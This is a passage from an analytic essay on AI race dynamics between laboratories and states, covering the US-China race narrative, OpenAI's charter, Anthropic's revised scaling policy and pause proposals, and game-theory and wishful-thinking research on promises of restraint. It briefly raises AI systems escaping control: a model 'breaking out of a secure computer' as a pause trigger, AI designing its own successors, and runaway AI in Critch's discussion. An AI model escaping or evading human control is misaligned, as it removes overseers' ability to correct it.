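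*Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, questions whether getting through the dangerous period is enough. Its main author, the philosopher William MacAskill, supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival and that a surviving civilisation will on average achieve only 10 per cent of what it could. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

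The figures are illustrative, but they support working on how people will share power and settle moral disagreements after AI arrives. They don't necessarily support restraint, because if most of the future's value depends on which values guide it, people confident in their own side's values have even more reason to want that side to win. MacAskill proposes preventing anyone from concentrating power and keeping options open, so that people with different values can bargain. A reader who accepts the calculation but not his proposal could support Amodei's coalition instead.

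### Who promoted the race, and for what

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's history shows how many different requests the race narrative has supported since then:

| When | Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Sam Altman | Billions in government funding for OpenAI |
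| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook | Fewer restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google | Five times as much military spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment |
| 2022 onwards | The Biden administration | Limits on China's access to advanced chips |
| 2024 | Opponents of a Californian AI safety bill, with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | No compulsory safety tests before release |
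| 2025 | The Trump administration | Fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and wide adoption of American AI abroad |

US officials have used competition with China to justify both withholding advanced chips from it and selling them to it. The Biden administration wanted to withhold them because some of its officials thought that the first country to reach AGI might dominate permanently. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined winning the AI race as having the world run on American technology. He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips.

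Each company's account of the race also tends to match its business. Nvidia sells chips and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants to keep chips from them. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration, using the rivalry to support requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. These statements are therefore poor evidence about China, though the companies may be sincere, since people tend to start or join companies whose business they believe in.

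The narrative's effect on what governments did is harder to judge. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors were warning about China. AI also became far more useful in those years, so the request would probably have grown anyway.

Transformer also has interests, which it discloses. Its main funder also paid for two of the research organisations that, by Transformer's account, influenced Biden's policy. Much of the history comes from a paper that its writer co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and one of the narrative's best-known critics. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh objected above all to the idea of a race for a decisive and lasting advantage over every other country, which he called a fiction that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. His criticism is compatible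 with ordinary competition between Chinese and American companies, which plainly exists.

### What China appears to want

China's public plans focus more on using AI across the economy than on building AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most detailed national AI strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 does briefly mention exploring paths towards general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would probably have to do.

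The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. They are doing so with much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that making language models larger will produce AGI, which they think will need a body that can act in the physical world.

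Amodei argues that the rivalry is real because China is second only to the United States in AI and is the country most likely to overtake it. China's government already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs. His argument doesn't require China's leaders to want AGI today, only to want it once its military value becomes obvious, as Aschenbrenner expects they will.

Public plans can also mislead, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. But neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner has produced evidence of a secret Chinese project. Like the American physicists of 1942 and the missile gap analysts, they reason from what a rival could do. On the public evidence, China is competing hard in AI but has not committed to a national race for AGI. Its current plans give little indication of what it would do if the United States slowed down.

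Werner argues that American talk of a decisive race could bring one about. If Chinese leaders believe the loser will be permanently subjugated, they have reason to catch up by any means, or to disrupt the chip supply by attacking Taiwan. Werner says China responded to the American export controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chipmaking, and by creating a new $47.5 billion fund for the chip industry in May 2024. The restrictions on metals look like retaliation. The fund is weaker evidence of a response to the controls, because it was the third of its kind in ten years and the first two came before the 2022 controls. China was already trying to make its own chips, although the controls probably made it try harder.

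There is also a little direct evidence that the narrative discourages restraint in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. That is one person's remark, reported by someone critical of the narrative, but it fits the mechanism Merton and Häggström would predict.

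### If it is coming anyway

Mark Fisher argued in 2025 that believing in an inevitable transformation creates pressure to move first. The reasoning can be easily reconstructed. People who are sure a technology will be built don't compare building it with a world in which nobody does, just as Nicholson's railway memorandum left out the case in which neither Britain nor Russia built. They choose only whether to be early or late, so even a small advantage to being early favours racing. The reasoning applies equally to people who look forward to the technology and people who dread it.

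Amodei wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", and in 2026 that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. He argues that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. He also thinks he can do more good by concentrating on the risks, because most of the benefits will arrive anyway but people can still change the risks. Belief in inevitability can therefore direct people towards safety work while making them unwilling to slow down.

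Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, disputes the premise. In an interview for the Carnegie Council, she argues that people decide what technology to build and who benefits from it. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because AGI might be certain to arrive eventually even if the date is not. A difference of five years could matter enormously to researchers trying to make it safe. Amodei himself assumes that the date can change, since he expects export controls to delay China by several years.

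### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. This might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company that would keep this promise has an enmity close to zero, meaning it is nearly indifferent to who wins.

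Anthropic is an obvious candidate for such a project, because its founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. OpenAI has still continued to compete with Anthropic.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Amodei gave the one-to-two-year date only "a decent chance", which may be less than even. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is about to get there first. The last condition matters most, because two equally advanced companies can each believe that they are ahead, and then the promise applies to neither. It would take effect only once one company had clearly lost the race, when the most dangerous part might already be over.

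OpenAI's circumstances have also changed since 2018, when it was a non-profit with few outside obligations. Its later investors expected it to compete, so its leaders would now find it far harder to hand their work to a rival, even if they still believed everything in the charter.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies made a similar promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

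In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause commitment and explained which of its original hopes had been met. It had hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies, and Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require something similar. The company had also hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its tests often could not show whether a model had reached one, and American politics moved towards competitiveness. Some of the strongest safeguards now looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

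Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) offers a rare chance to see how rivals respond when one company announces restraint. The hope that others would follow was partly self-fulfilling, since Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have adopted such frameworks. But writing a policy is much easier than delaying a product, and neither their account nor Anthropic's describes a rival slowing down because of the RSP.

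The old commitment was also weaker than many people had thought. It always had an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund explain that the second version, in 2024, widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection.

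Many outsiders, and apparently some staff, had believed that Anthropic was firmly bound by its Responsible Scaling Policy. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the change to the policy, recalls Anthropic employees insisting more than a dozen times that it was binding. An Anthropic executive, however, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

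Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, makes its remaining commitments to delay depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
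| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Competitors are close and some have weak safety measures | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

"Highly capable" here means roughly a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. The first two promises match the reasoning in the formal models, in which a clear leader can safely wait and evenly matched players hold back if they are confident the others will. The last row describes the race that most worries people, and the policy leaves the company free to choose in that case. Anthropic's reason is that if only careful developers stopped, "the developers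 with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not honour. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also point out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a very expensive delay. They worry most that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding the new public risk reports that Anthropic now requires of itself.

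It is less clear what the change reveals about Anthropic's beliefs. The company may have lost hope in coordination, as its explanation suggests. Or it may have learned how much a pause would cost, or come under pressure from investors and customers, and then found a respectable reason. Its public explanation could be the same in each case, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done in 2026 if it still held its 2023 beliefs. The company also revised the promise before it had to pause, so the record doesn't show whether it would have kept the promise.

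In April 2026, however, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release because it could find security flaws in software. By June the company had launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards. Anthropic was evidently willing to delay sales over a specific danger it could demonstrate, but it kept developing new models in the meantime.

### Asking everyone to stop

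On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report on the possibility that AI will soon design its own successors. The company wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development (quoted in Internet Governance Project, *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause*, 2026). In January, Amodei had called slowing down untenable because nobody could enforce it. The two statements are compatible, because in June the company asked for a way to enforce a slowdown.

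*Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that the pause the report describes would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The report cites the INF Treaty as a precedent for verification but warns that such systems took decades to build. An AI training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Goldstein also points out that the report never mentions China, although a global pause would be impossible without it.

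Outside observers have suggested other motives for Anthropic's proposal and questioned the danger itself. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public and was worth almost $1 trillion. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai treats the proposal as part of a longer strategy that also includes defence work, cybersecurity and lobbying. The Internet Governance Project has published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI.

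A company gives up very little by calling for a joint pause until others accept it. The call makes the company look responsible, and a pause that took effect while it was ahead would preserve its position. A sincerely frightened company would make the same call, so the call alone doesn't show whether a company is sincere. Anthropic's earlier statements don't resolve this either. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic said that keeping democracies in the lead was one of the issues that deserved more urgency. Amodei's plan to use a lead for safety could include wanting both that lead and the option to pause. Anthropic would give better evidence of sincerity by accepting inspectors who could confirm that it had stopped a training run, on the same terms it asks of its rivals.

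### Talks between governments

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on very little about AI. Their officials first met formally to discuss its risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement had no means of verification, but neither side gave up anything it obviously wanted, so cheating would have brought little benefit.

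In spring 2026 the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Transformer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side. Around the same time, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Conservatives also attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for joining two Chinese scientists on a panel to call for cooperation. An American negotiator who offered restraint would therefore face opponents at home as well as doubts about Beijing.

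Britain has since proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from the Prime Minister's Office, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would by itself limit how fast anyone develops AI, but disclosure and independent checks could give rivals some of the information they would need before agreeing to a limit.

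The compact is still only a proposal. In September a parliamentary committee called for a British AI law, but in December *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham had indicated international principles should come first. Like Anthropic, Britain is asking for joint rules before accepting stricter ones of its own.

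## When hope is taken for evidence or for a commitment

A British official drafting the Manchester Compact might reasonably hope that Washington and Beijing will sign it, but would be wrong to tell the defence ministry to plan as though they already had. Treating a friendly speech from either capital as a promise would be a different mistake. The speaker may be sincere, but that government would face no penalty for acting otherwise next year.

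### Assuming the agreement

Suppose a rival will hold back with a probability of 0.8 if there is an agreement with inspections, and 0.3 if there isn't. The agreement has a 0.2 chance of existing. The overall chance that the rival holds back is then

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4

In the stag hunt between two laboratories, restraint was the better choice only if the chance that the rival would also hold back was above 2/3. At a chance of 0.4, restraint scores 1.6 on average and racing scores 2.4. An adviser who uses 0.8 instead gets 3.2 for restraint and 2.8 for racing, and so recommends restraint. The adviser has correctly judged how likely the rival would be to hold back under an agreement, but has also assumed that the agreement exists. The agreement would have to be about 73 per cent likely for the overall chance to reach 2/3.

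The adviser might reply that confidence in the agreement helps to bring it about. If so, the estimate should include that effect. For example, if public optimism raised the chance of an agreement from 0.2 to 0.3, the rival's overall chance of holding back would rise from 0.4 to 0.45. A belief's good effects can justify encouraging it, but they make it more likely to be true only to the extent that they change the events it predicts.

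### What people would like to be true

Experiments suggest that people's wishes can affect their estimates, though not in every setting. In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. Students in the role of "Farmers" earned more if that price was high, "Bakers" earned more if it was low, and everyone earned a bonus for accuracy. Although both groups saw the same charts, Farmers predicted prices £452 higher on average than Bakers, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. The gap was £390 when it included 13 students who admitted shading their answers.

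The gap was larger where the evidence was weaker: £635 for the charts students found hardest to judge and £269 for the others. Raising the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not reduce it. More confident students were more biased, with a gap of £628 compared with £276 for less confident students.

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later attempt by other researchers to repeat this result found apparent pessimism instead. The paper's own five experiments, with 1,714 people, suggest that wishful thinking is mainly a response to threats. In the first four, participants said which of two patterns they had seen on a screen. One of the patterns brought a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock or a loss of money, and their answers could not affect that chance. They identified the harmless pattern correctly 78.1 per cent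 of the time and the threatening one 69.8 per cent.

In the fifth experiment, 600 people faced the same sums of money, described to half of them as losses and to the other half as gains. Those facing losses were about 14 percentage points less accurate when the pattern was bad news. Those facing gains showed a bias of about 5 points in the opposite direction, perhaps because some were hedging.

If this carries over to technology races, hope about safety deserves more suspicion than hope about abundance, because it is a belief that something frightening won't happen. The same bias could make an official underrate a dangerous rival, so correcting for it would not always favour restraint. Engelmann and colleagues caution that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Recognising a pattern on a screen is very different from assessing a weapons programme.

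In their experiments, bonuses up to 200 times larger did not reduce the bias in tasks where extra effort barely improved accuracy. In a task where people could count coloured dots, a larger bonus reduced the bias among those who sometimes counted, and those who always counted showed little bias. High stakes may therefore not protect a minister from wishful thinking, but better evidence might.

Markets don't necessarily correct the problem either. Seybert (2009), in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, reports that people bet more heavily on outcomes they want, and that other traders mistake those bets for a sign of good information. A laboratory that spends billions on computers because it hopes a method will work may similarly convince its rivals that it has good information, and may become more confident in the method itself. Mayraz cites a 1968 study in which people at a racetrack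 became more confident in a horse once they had bet on it.

### Patience and the distant future

Some optimists offer arguments about the long run that anyone can examine, regardless of what they hope is true. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2013 blog post that "what natural selection selects for is patience," so the people who care today about what happens in a thousand years will have the most influence then.

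Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, divides the argument into three premises. People who care most about the future will influence it most, their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, and a future shaped by people with good values will be good. Crawford disputes all three. To examine the second, Crawford borrows an equation from evolutionary game theory:

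rate of change of a group's share = its share × (its rate of spread − the average rate of spread)

Suppose well-meaning people who think about the long run start as 1 per cent of the population. If their yearly rate of spread is 1.5 and everyone else's is 1, they make up about 60 per cent after ten years. But Nazis and religious extremists can also care intensely about the distant future. When Crawford adds a fanatical group that starts at 0.2 per cent and spreads at a rate of 1.8, the well-meaning group peaks at just over 20 per cent and then shrinks. By the fifteenth year, the fanatics make up more than 90 per cent of the modelled population.

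The rates are invented, and Crawford admits that a fanatical group is unlikely to spread faster indefinitely. The example still shows a gap in the argument, because patient people can want terrible things. Crawford also doubts that patient people will have the most influence, because someone who cares about the far future and knows how little anyone understands it may hesitate to take a drastic, irreversible step that a leader with only short-term aims would take.

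The third premise is false if good intentions aren't enough. Well-meaning people with sole control of advanced AI might fail to give it their values, or they might succeed and later decide that those values were mistaken.

Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good. That doesn't rule out a rough estimate, and a list of ways to fail doesn't show that failure is likely. But even if Christiano is right, a trend over a thousand years can't favour anyone unless somebody survives, and it is almost no evidence about whether a particular rival will hold back in the next two years.

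### Agreement among strangers

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch takes some comfort from the idea that reasoning beings anywhere could ask which rules other reasoning beings would accept. Theorists of "acausal trade" imagine two civilisations that can never exchange a signal. Each works out what the other would want and do, and acts as though they had made a deal. Critch argued in 2023 that shared norms matter more than deals between pairs, an idea he calls "acausal normalcy". He expects many reasoning beings to favour respect for boundaries, which include cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. One such rule is to get people's consent before entering their home, and another is to get a planet's consent before visiting it.

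This looks circular, because each party may keep a norm only if the others will. Critch points to a short result in logic, Payor's lemma, to show that such reasoning can come to an end. Let x stand for "everyone keeps the norm", and let ☐ mean "it is provable that". The lemma needs one condition:

☐(☐x → x) → x

In words, the parties will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of their keeping it would lead them to keep it. Suppose there were a proof of x. It would also prove the weaker statement in the brackets, so by the condition the parties would keep the norm. A proof of x would therefore lead to x. This reasoning is itself a proof of the bracketed statement, so the condition applies and x follows.

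The result depends on the parties' already being willing to cooperate on those terms. A developer who will race regardless of what anyone proves doesn't meet this condition, and the lemma gives that developer no reason to change.

Critch doesn't claim that such norms make humanity safe. He writes that they are "not laws of physics that automatically control how everything is", and that humans break them all the time. He strongly suspects that AI systems would not discover and obey them automatically.

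Other writers doubted the more hopeful part too. Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory, asked why civilisations would settle on norms instead of merging their goals. Critch replied that merging goals leaves each party vulnerable, so the parties would first need rules about boundaries. Dai also suggested that if most civilisations lose control of their AI, runaway AI systems might make up most of the parties to any agreement. Another critic expected the most expansionist civilisations to gain most of the resources, which is close to Dafoe's argument about competition on Earth. A third thought people might be able to work out the norms, but that the norms would be irrelevant during the dangerous years when humanity first builds powerful AI. Critch agreed that humanity seems quite likely to destroy itself with AI fairly soon.

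Accepting Critch's argument therefore gives an official no reason to change the 0.4 in the earlier example.

### When faith helps to create the fact

The philosopher W. K. Clifford thought it wrong to believe anything without sufficient evidence. In his best-known example, retold in the University of Notre Dame's *Is it ever ok to believe something without sufficient evidence?*, a shipowner believes without good grounds that his ship is seaworthy. It sinks with everyone aboard, and Clifford holds the owner responsible for their deaths.

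William James replied in *The Will to Believe*, an 1896 lecture reprinted in Oklahoma State University's metaphysics readings, *Unit 2*. He describes a train full of brave passengers who let a few robbers take everything. The robbers can count on one another, but each passenger expects to be shot before anyone else stands up. If they all believed that the whole carriage would rise together, they would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. James concludes that where "faith in a fact can help create the fact", it makes no sense to forbid faith that comes before the evidence.

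This is the best defence of hope about coordination, since people who demand proof of trustworthiness before they trust anyone may never get it. But James says that in dealings with nature, people are "recorders, not makers, of the truth", and he recommends keeping an open mind until the evidence comes in. Whether a ship is sound or an AI system is controllable is mostly a question about nature, so his defence doesn't extend to hope about safety.

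Even on the train, a private belief isn't enough. A passenger who is wrongly certain that everyone will rise stands up alone and gets shot. Suppose resistance works only if all 20 passengers rise. If one stands and each of the others independently has a 95 per cent chance of rising, the chance that all 19 do so is only 38 per cent. To create the faith James describes, passengers have to do something the others can see.

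James also asks why being fooled by hope should be worse than being fooled by fear. In the stag hunt it is worse, since a player who trusts a rival that races scores 0 instead of 2, while one who distrusts a rival that holds back scores 3 instead of 4. Other payoffs could reverse the order. But James claimed the right to choose his own form of risk where his own stake was important. The shipowner risked other people's lives, and a laboratory head who is too hopeful about safety does the same.

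### Acting on a hope without believing it

People can also act on a hope without changing their estimate of its chances. Häggström rejects deliberate bias towards either optimism or pessimism, but he accepts, as a working assumption, that people's choices can affect the odds of a good future. People can act on that assumption without thinking a good future is likely.

In the inspected-agreement example, negotiators could prepare a draft because the rival might sign it, while the officials who set the pace of development keep using 0.4. The government could also plan to hold back only if the agreement comes into force. That plan scores 2.48 on average, slightly better than the 2.4 for always racing and much better than the 1.6 for always holding back. If negotiation raised the chance of an agreement from 0.2 to 0.5, the average would rise to 2.75, so a government can have good reason to work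 hard for a treaty it expects to fail.

One objection is that nobody works hard for something they consider unlikely. But the Florida donors gave more when they read that their candidate was slightly behind, so people don't always need to feel they are winning. The opposite danger is that the assumption gradually becomes a belief, as happened with Britain's Ten Year Rule. An expiry date would have forced someone to look at the evidence again. Having someone other than the negotiators estimate the odds would also help, because a diplomat who has spent years on a treaty has a stake in it, as Mayraz's Farmers had in the price of wheat.

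### When a promise is only talk

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and nothing binds the speaker to it. Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine Sally applying to a company with two jobs, one suited to high ability and one to low. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, perhaps because it pays more, the company learns nothing from her claim to have high ability.

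Robert Aumann applied the same reasoning to agreements in 1990. He used a game with these scores:

| One player's choice | Other player cooperates | Other player plays safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 9 | 0 |
| Play safe | 8 | 7 |

An agreement to cooperate does not necessarily enforce itself, even though neither player gains by switching if both cooperate. A player who secretly plans to play safe will also propose cooperation, because that player scores 8 if the other cooperates and only 7 if the other doesn't. Since honest and dishonest players would say the same thing, Aumann argued, neither can tell from their agreement what the other will do. Each still needs to be 87.5 per cent confident that the other will cooperate before doing so.

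The stag hunt between the two laboratories has the same weakness. A laboratory that plans to race scores 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival also races, so it benefits from promising restraint.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested Aumann's argument with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds, with a different partner each time. In one game, a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the partner did, and so had no reason to mislead them. In the other, slightly different payoffs created the motive to mislead that Aumann had described. In half the sessions, both players first made non-binding announcements of what they intended to do.

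| Result | No motive to mislead | Motive to mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated, no announcements | 2% | 5.5% |
| Both cooperated, with announcements | 70% | 18.5% |
| Only one cooperated, no announcements | 30% | 27% |
| Only one cooperated, with announcements | 13.5% | 47% |
| Players who kept a promise to cooperate | 87% | 45% |

Talk helped modestly even in the second game, so Aumann was too pessimistic in saying that it conveys no information. But it also left many more players cooperating while the other did not. Even after both players had promised to cooperate, they did so less than half the time. Someone who believes a rival's promise of restraint in a game like this is more likely to be exploited than if the two had never spoken.

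Unlike partners in the experiment, who never met twice, governments and laboratories deal with each other for years, can lose their reputations, and can keep talking. Aumann and Hart (2003) found in *Long Cheap Talk* that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when one side is better informed.

Overoptimism can lead people to break promises they meant to keep. In a laboratory experiment by Fischer and Grosch (2025), people who were overconfident about how much they would produce were more likely than others to break their contracts. Breaches were also more frequent when random shocks could hide a person's misjudgment. A laboratory head who is too optimistic about how quickly engineers can finish the safety work may therefore break a sincere promise.

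### Making a promise hold

Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics with Aumann, studied situations in which people have some interests in common and others in conflict. One of his best-known ideas is that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has reason to believe it will fight.

A deposit can do something similar for restraint. Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone pays 5, mutual restraint 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. Now suppose each laboratory hands a deposit worth F points to a third party, and loses it if it races while the other holds back. Racing alone then pays 5 − F. If F is at least 1, restraint is worthwhile for a laboratory whose confidence in its rival is at least

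2 / (1 + F)

A deposit of 2 points lowers the required confidence to 67 per cent, 3 points to 50 per cent and 9 points to 20 per cent. With a 3-point deposit, a laboratory that races scores 2 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by falsely promising restraint. Its rival therefore has more reason to believe such a promise.

The deposit has less effect if cheating is hard to detect. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, a deposit of 3 has the effect of a deposit of 1.5, and the required confidence rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

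It can be dangerous for one laboratory to make itself unable to race when its rival has promised nothing. The rival scores 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, so it races, and the first laboratory scores 0. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) gave the Cold War as a case in which disarming would have led to war.

A hope becomes a commitment by acquiring four features, shown here with invented examples:

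| Feature | Only a hope | A commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stated trigger | "We will slow down if the risks become serious" | Training stops if a named test shows that a model can break out of a secure computer |
| Observable conduct | "We take great care" | Inspectors can check electricity use and the records of every large training run |
| A cost for breach | Some embarrassment | An independent body keeps a large deposit |
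| Reciprocity | "We hope that others will follow" | Each side must hold back for as long as inspectors confirm that the other is doing so |

A promise with only some of these features can fail because of the one it lacks. The Biological Weapons Convention bound its members to the same rule but gave them no way to observe each other's conduct. OpenAI's charter names a trigger but lets OpenAI judge when it has been met. In a reciprocal agreement, a false alarm could end the agreement if each side decides for itself whether the other has cheated. An inspector both sides trust reduces that risk.

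### Trusting one's own side

Confidence that others will hold back can also tempt people to race. In a stag hunt, that confidence makes restraint more attractive, but in a one-round prisoner's dilemma a laboratory still does better by racing, and racing may also feel safer if it expects no retaliation. Someone who wants to spread hope about coordination therefore needs to know how the rivals rank the outcomes. If the rivals would gain by cheating, penalties should come before any reassurance that others will hold back.

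Confidence in one's own good intentions is harder to guard against because it feels like a virtue. Suppose two laboratory heads both value the future at 100 if the winner shares its gains and 20 if it doesn't. Each is 90 per cent sure that their own laboratory would share, but only 30 per cent sure that the other would. Each then values winning at 92 and losing at 44, a gap of 48. If both laboratories are in fact 60 per cent likely to share, victory by either is worth 68 and the true gap is zero. The perceived gap exists only because each head trusts their own laboratory more than the other, so both may race to win even if they are sincere, generous and hopeful about the future.

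Some difference in trust is reasonable, since people know their own plans better than a rival's. But a laboratory head can't be sure what investors, governments or a successor will want once the technology exists. Mayraz describes experiments in which people took the two sides of a lawsuit and predicted what a judge would award. Plaintiffs expected significantly more than defendants, and the disagreement led some pairs to miss a settlement that would have left both better off. The participants may have been engaging in wishful thinking, or they may have remembered their own side's arguments better. Either could happen to people who spend years inside one company or government.

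A laboratory head who is 90 per cent sure of sharing could commit the laboratory to it now, with a contract that outsiders can enforce. The rival, which puts the chance of sharing at 30 per cent, would then have reason to raise its estimate and care less about losing. The laboratory would give up little that it wasn't already planning to share. Investors might block the contract, but a head who won't propose one is probably less than 90 per cent sure.
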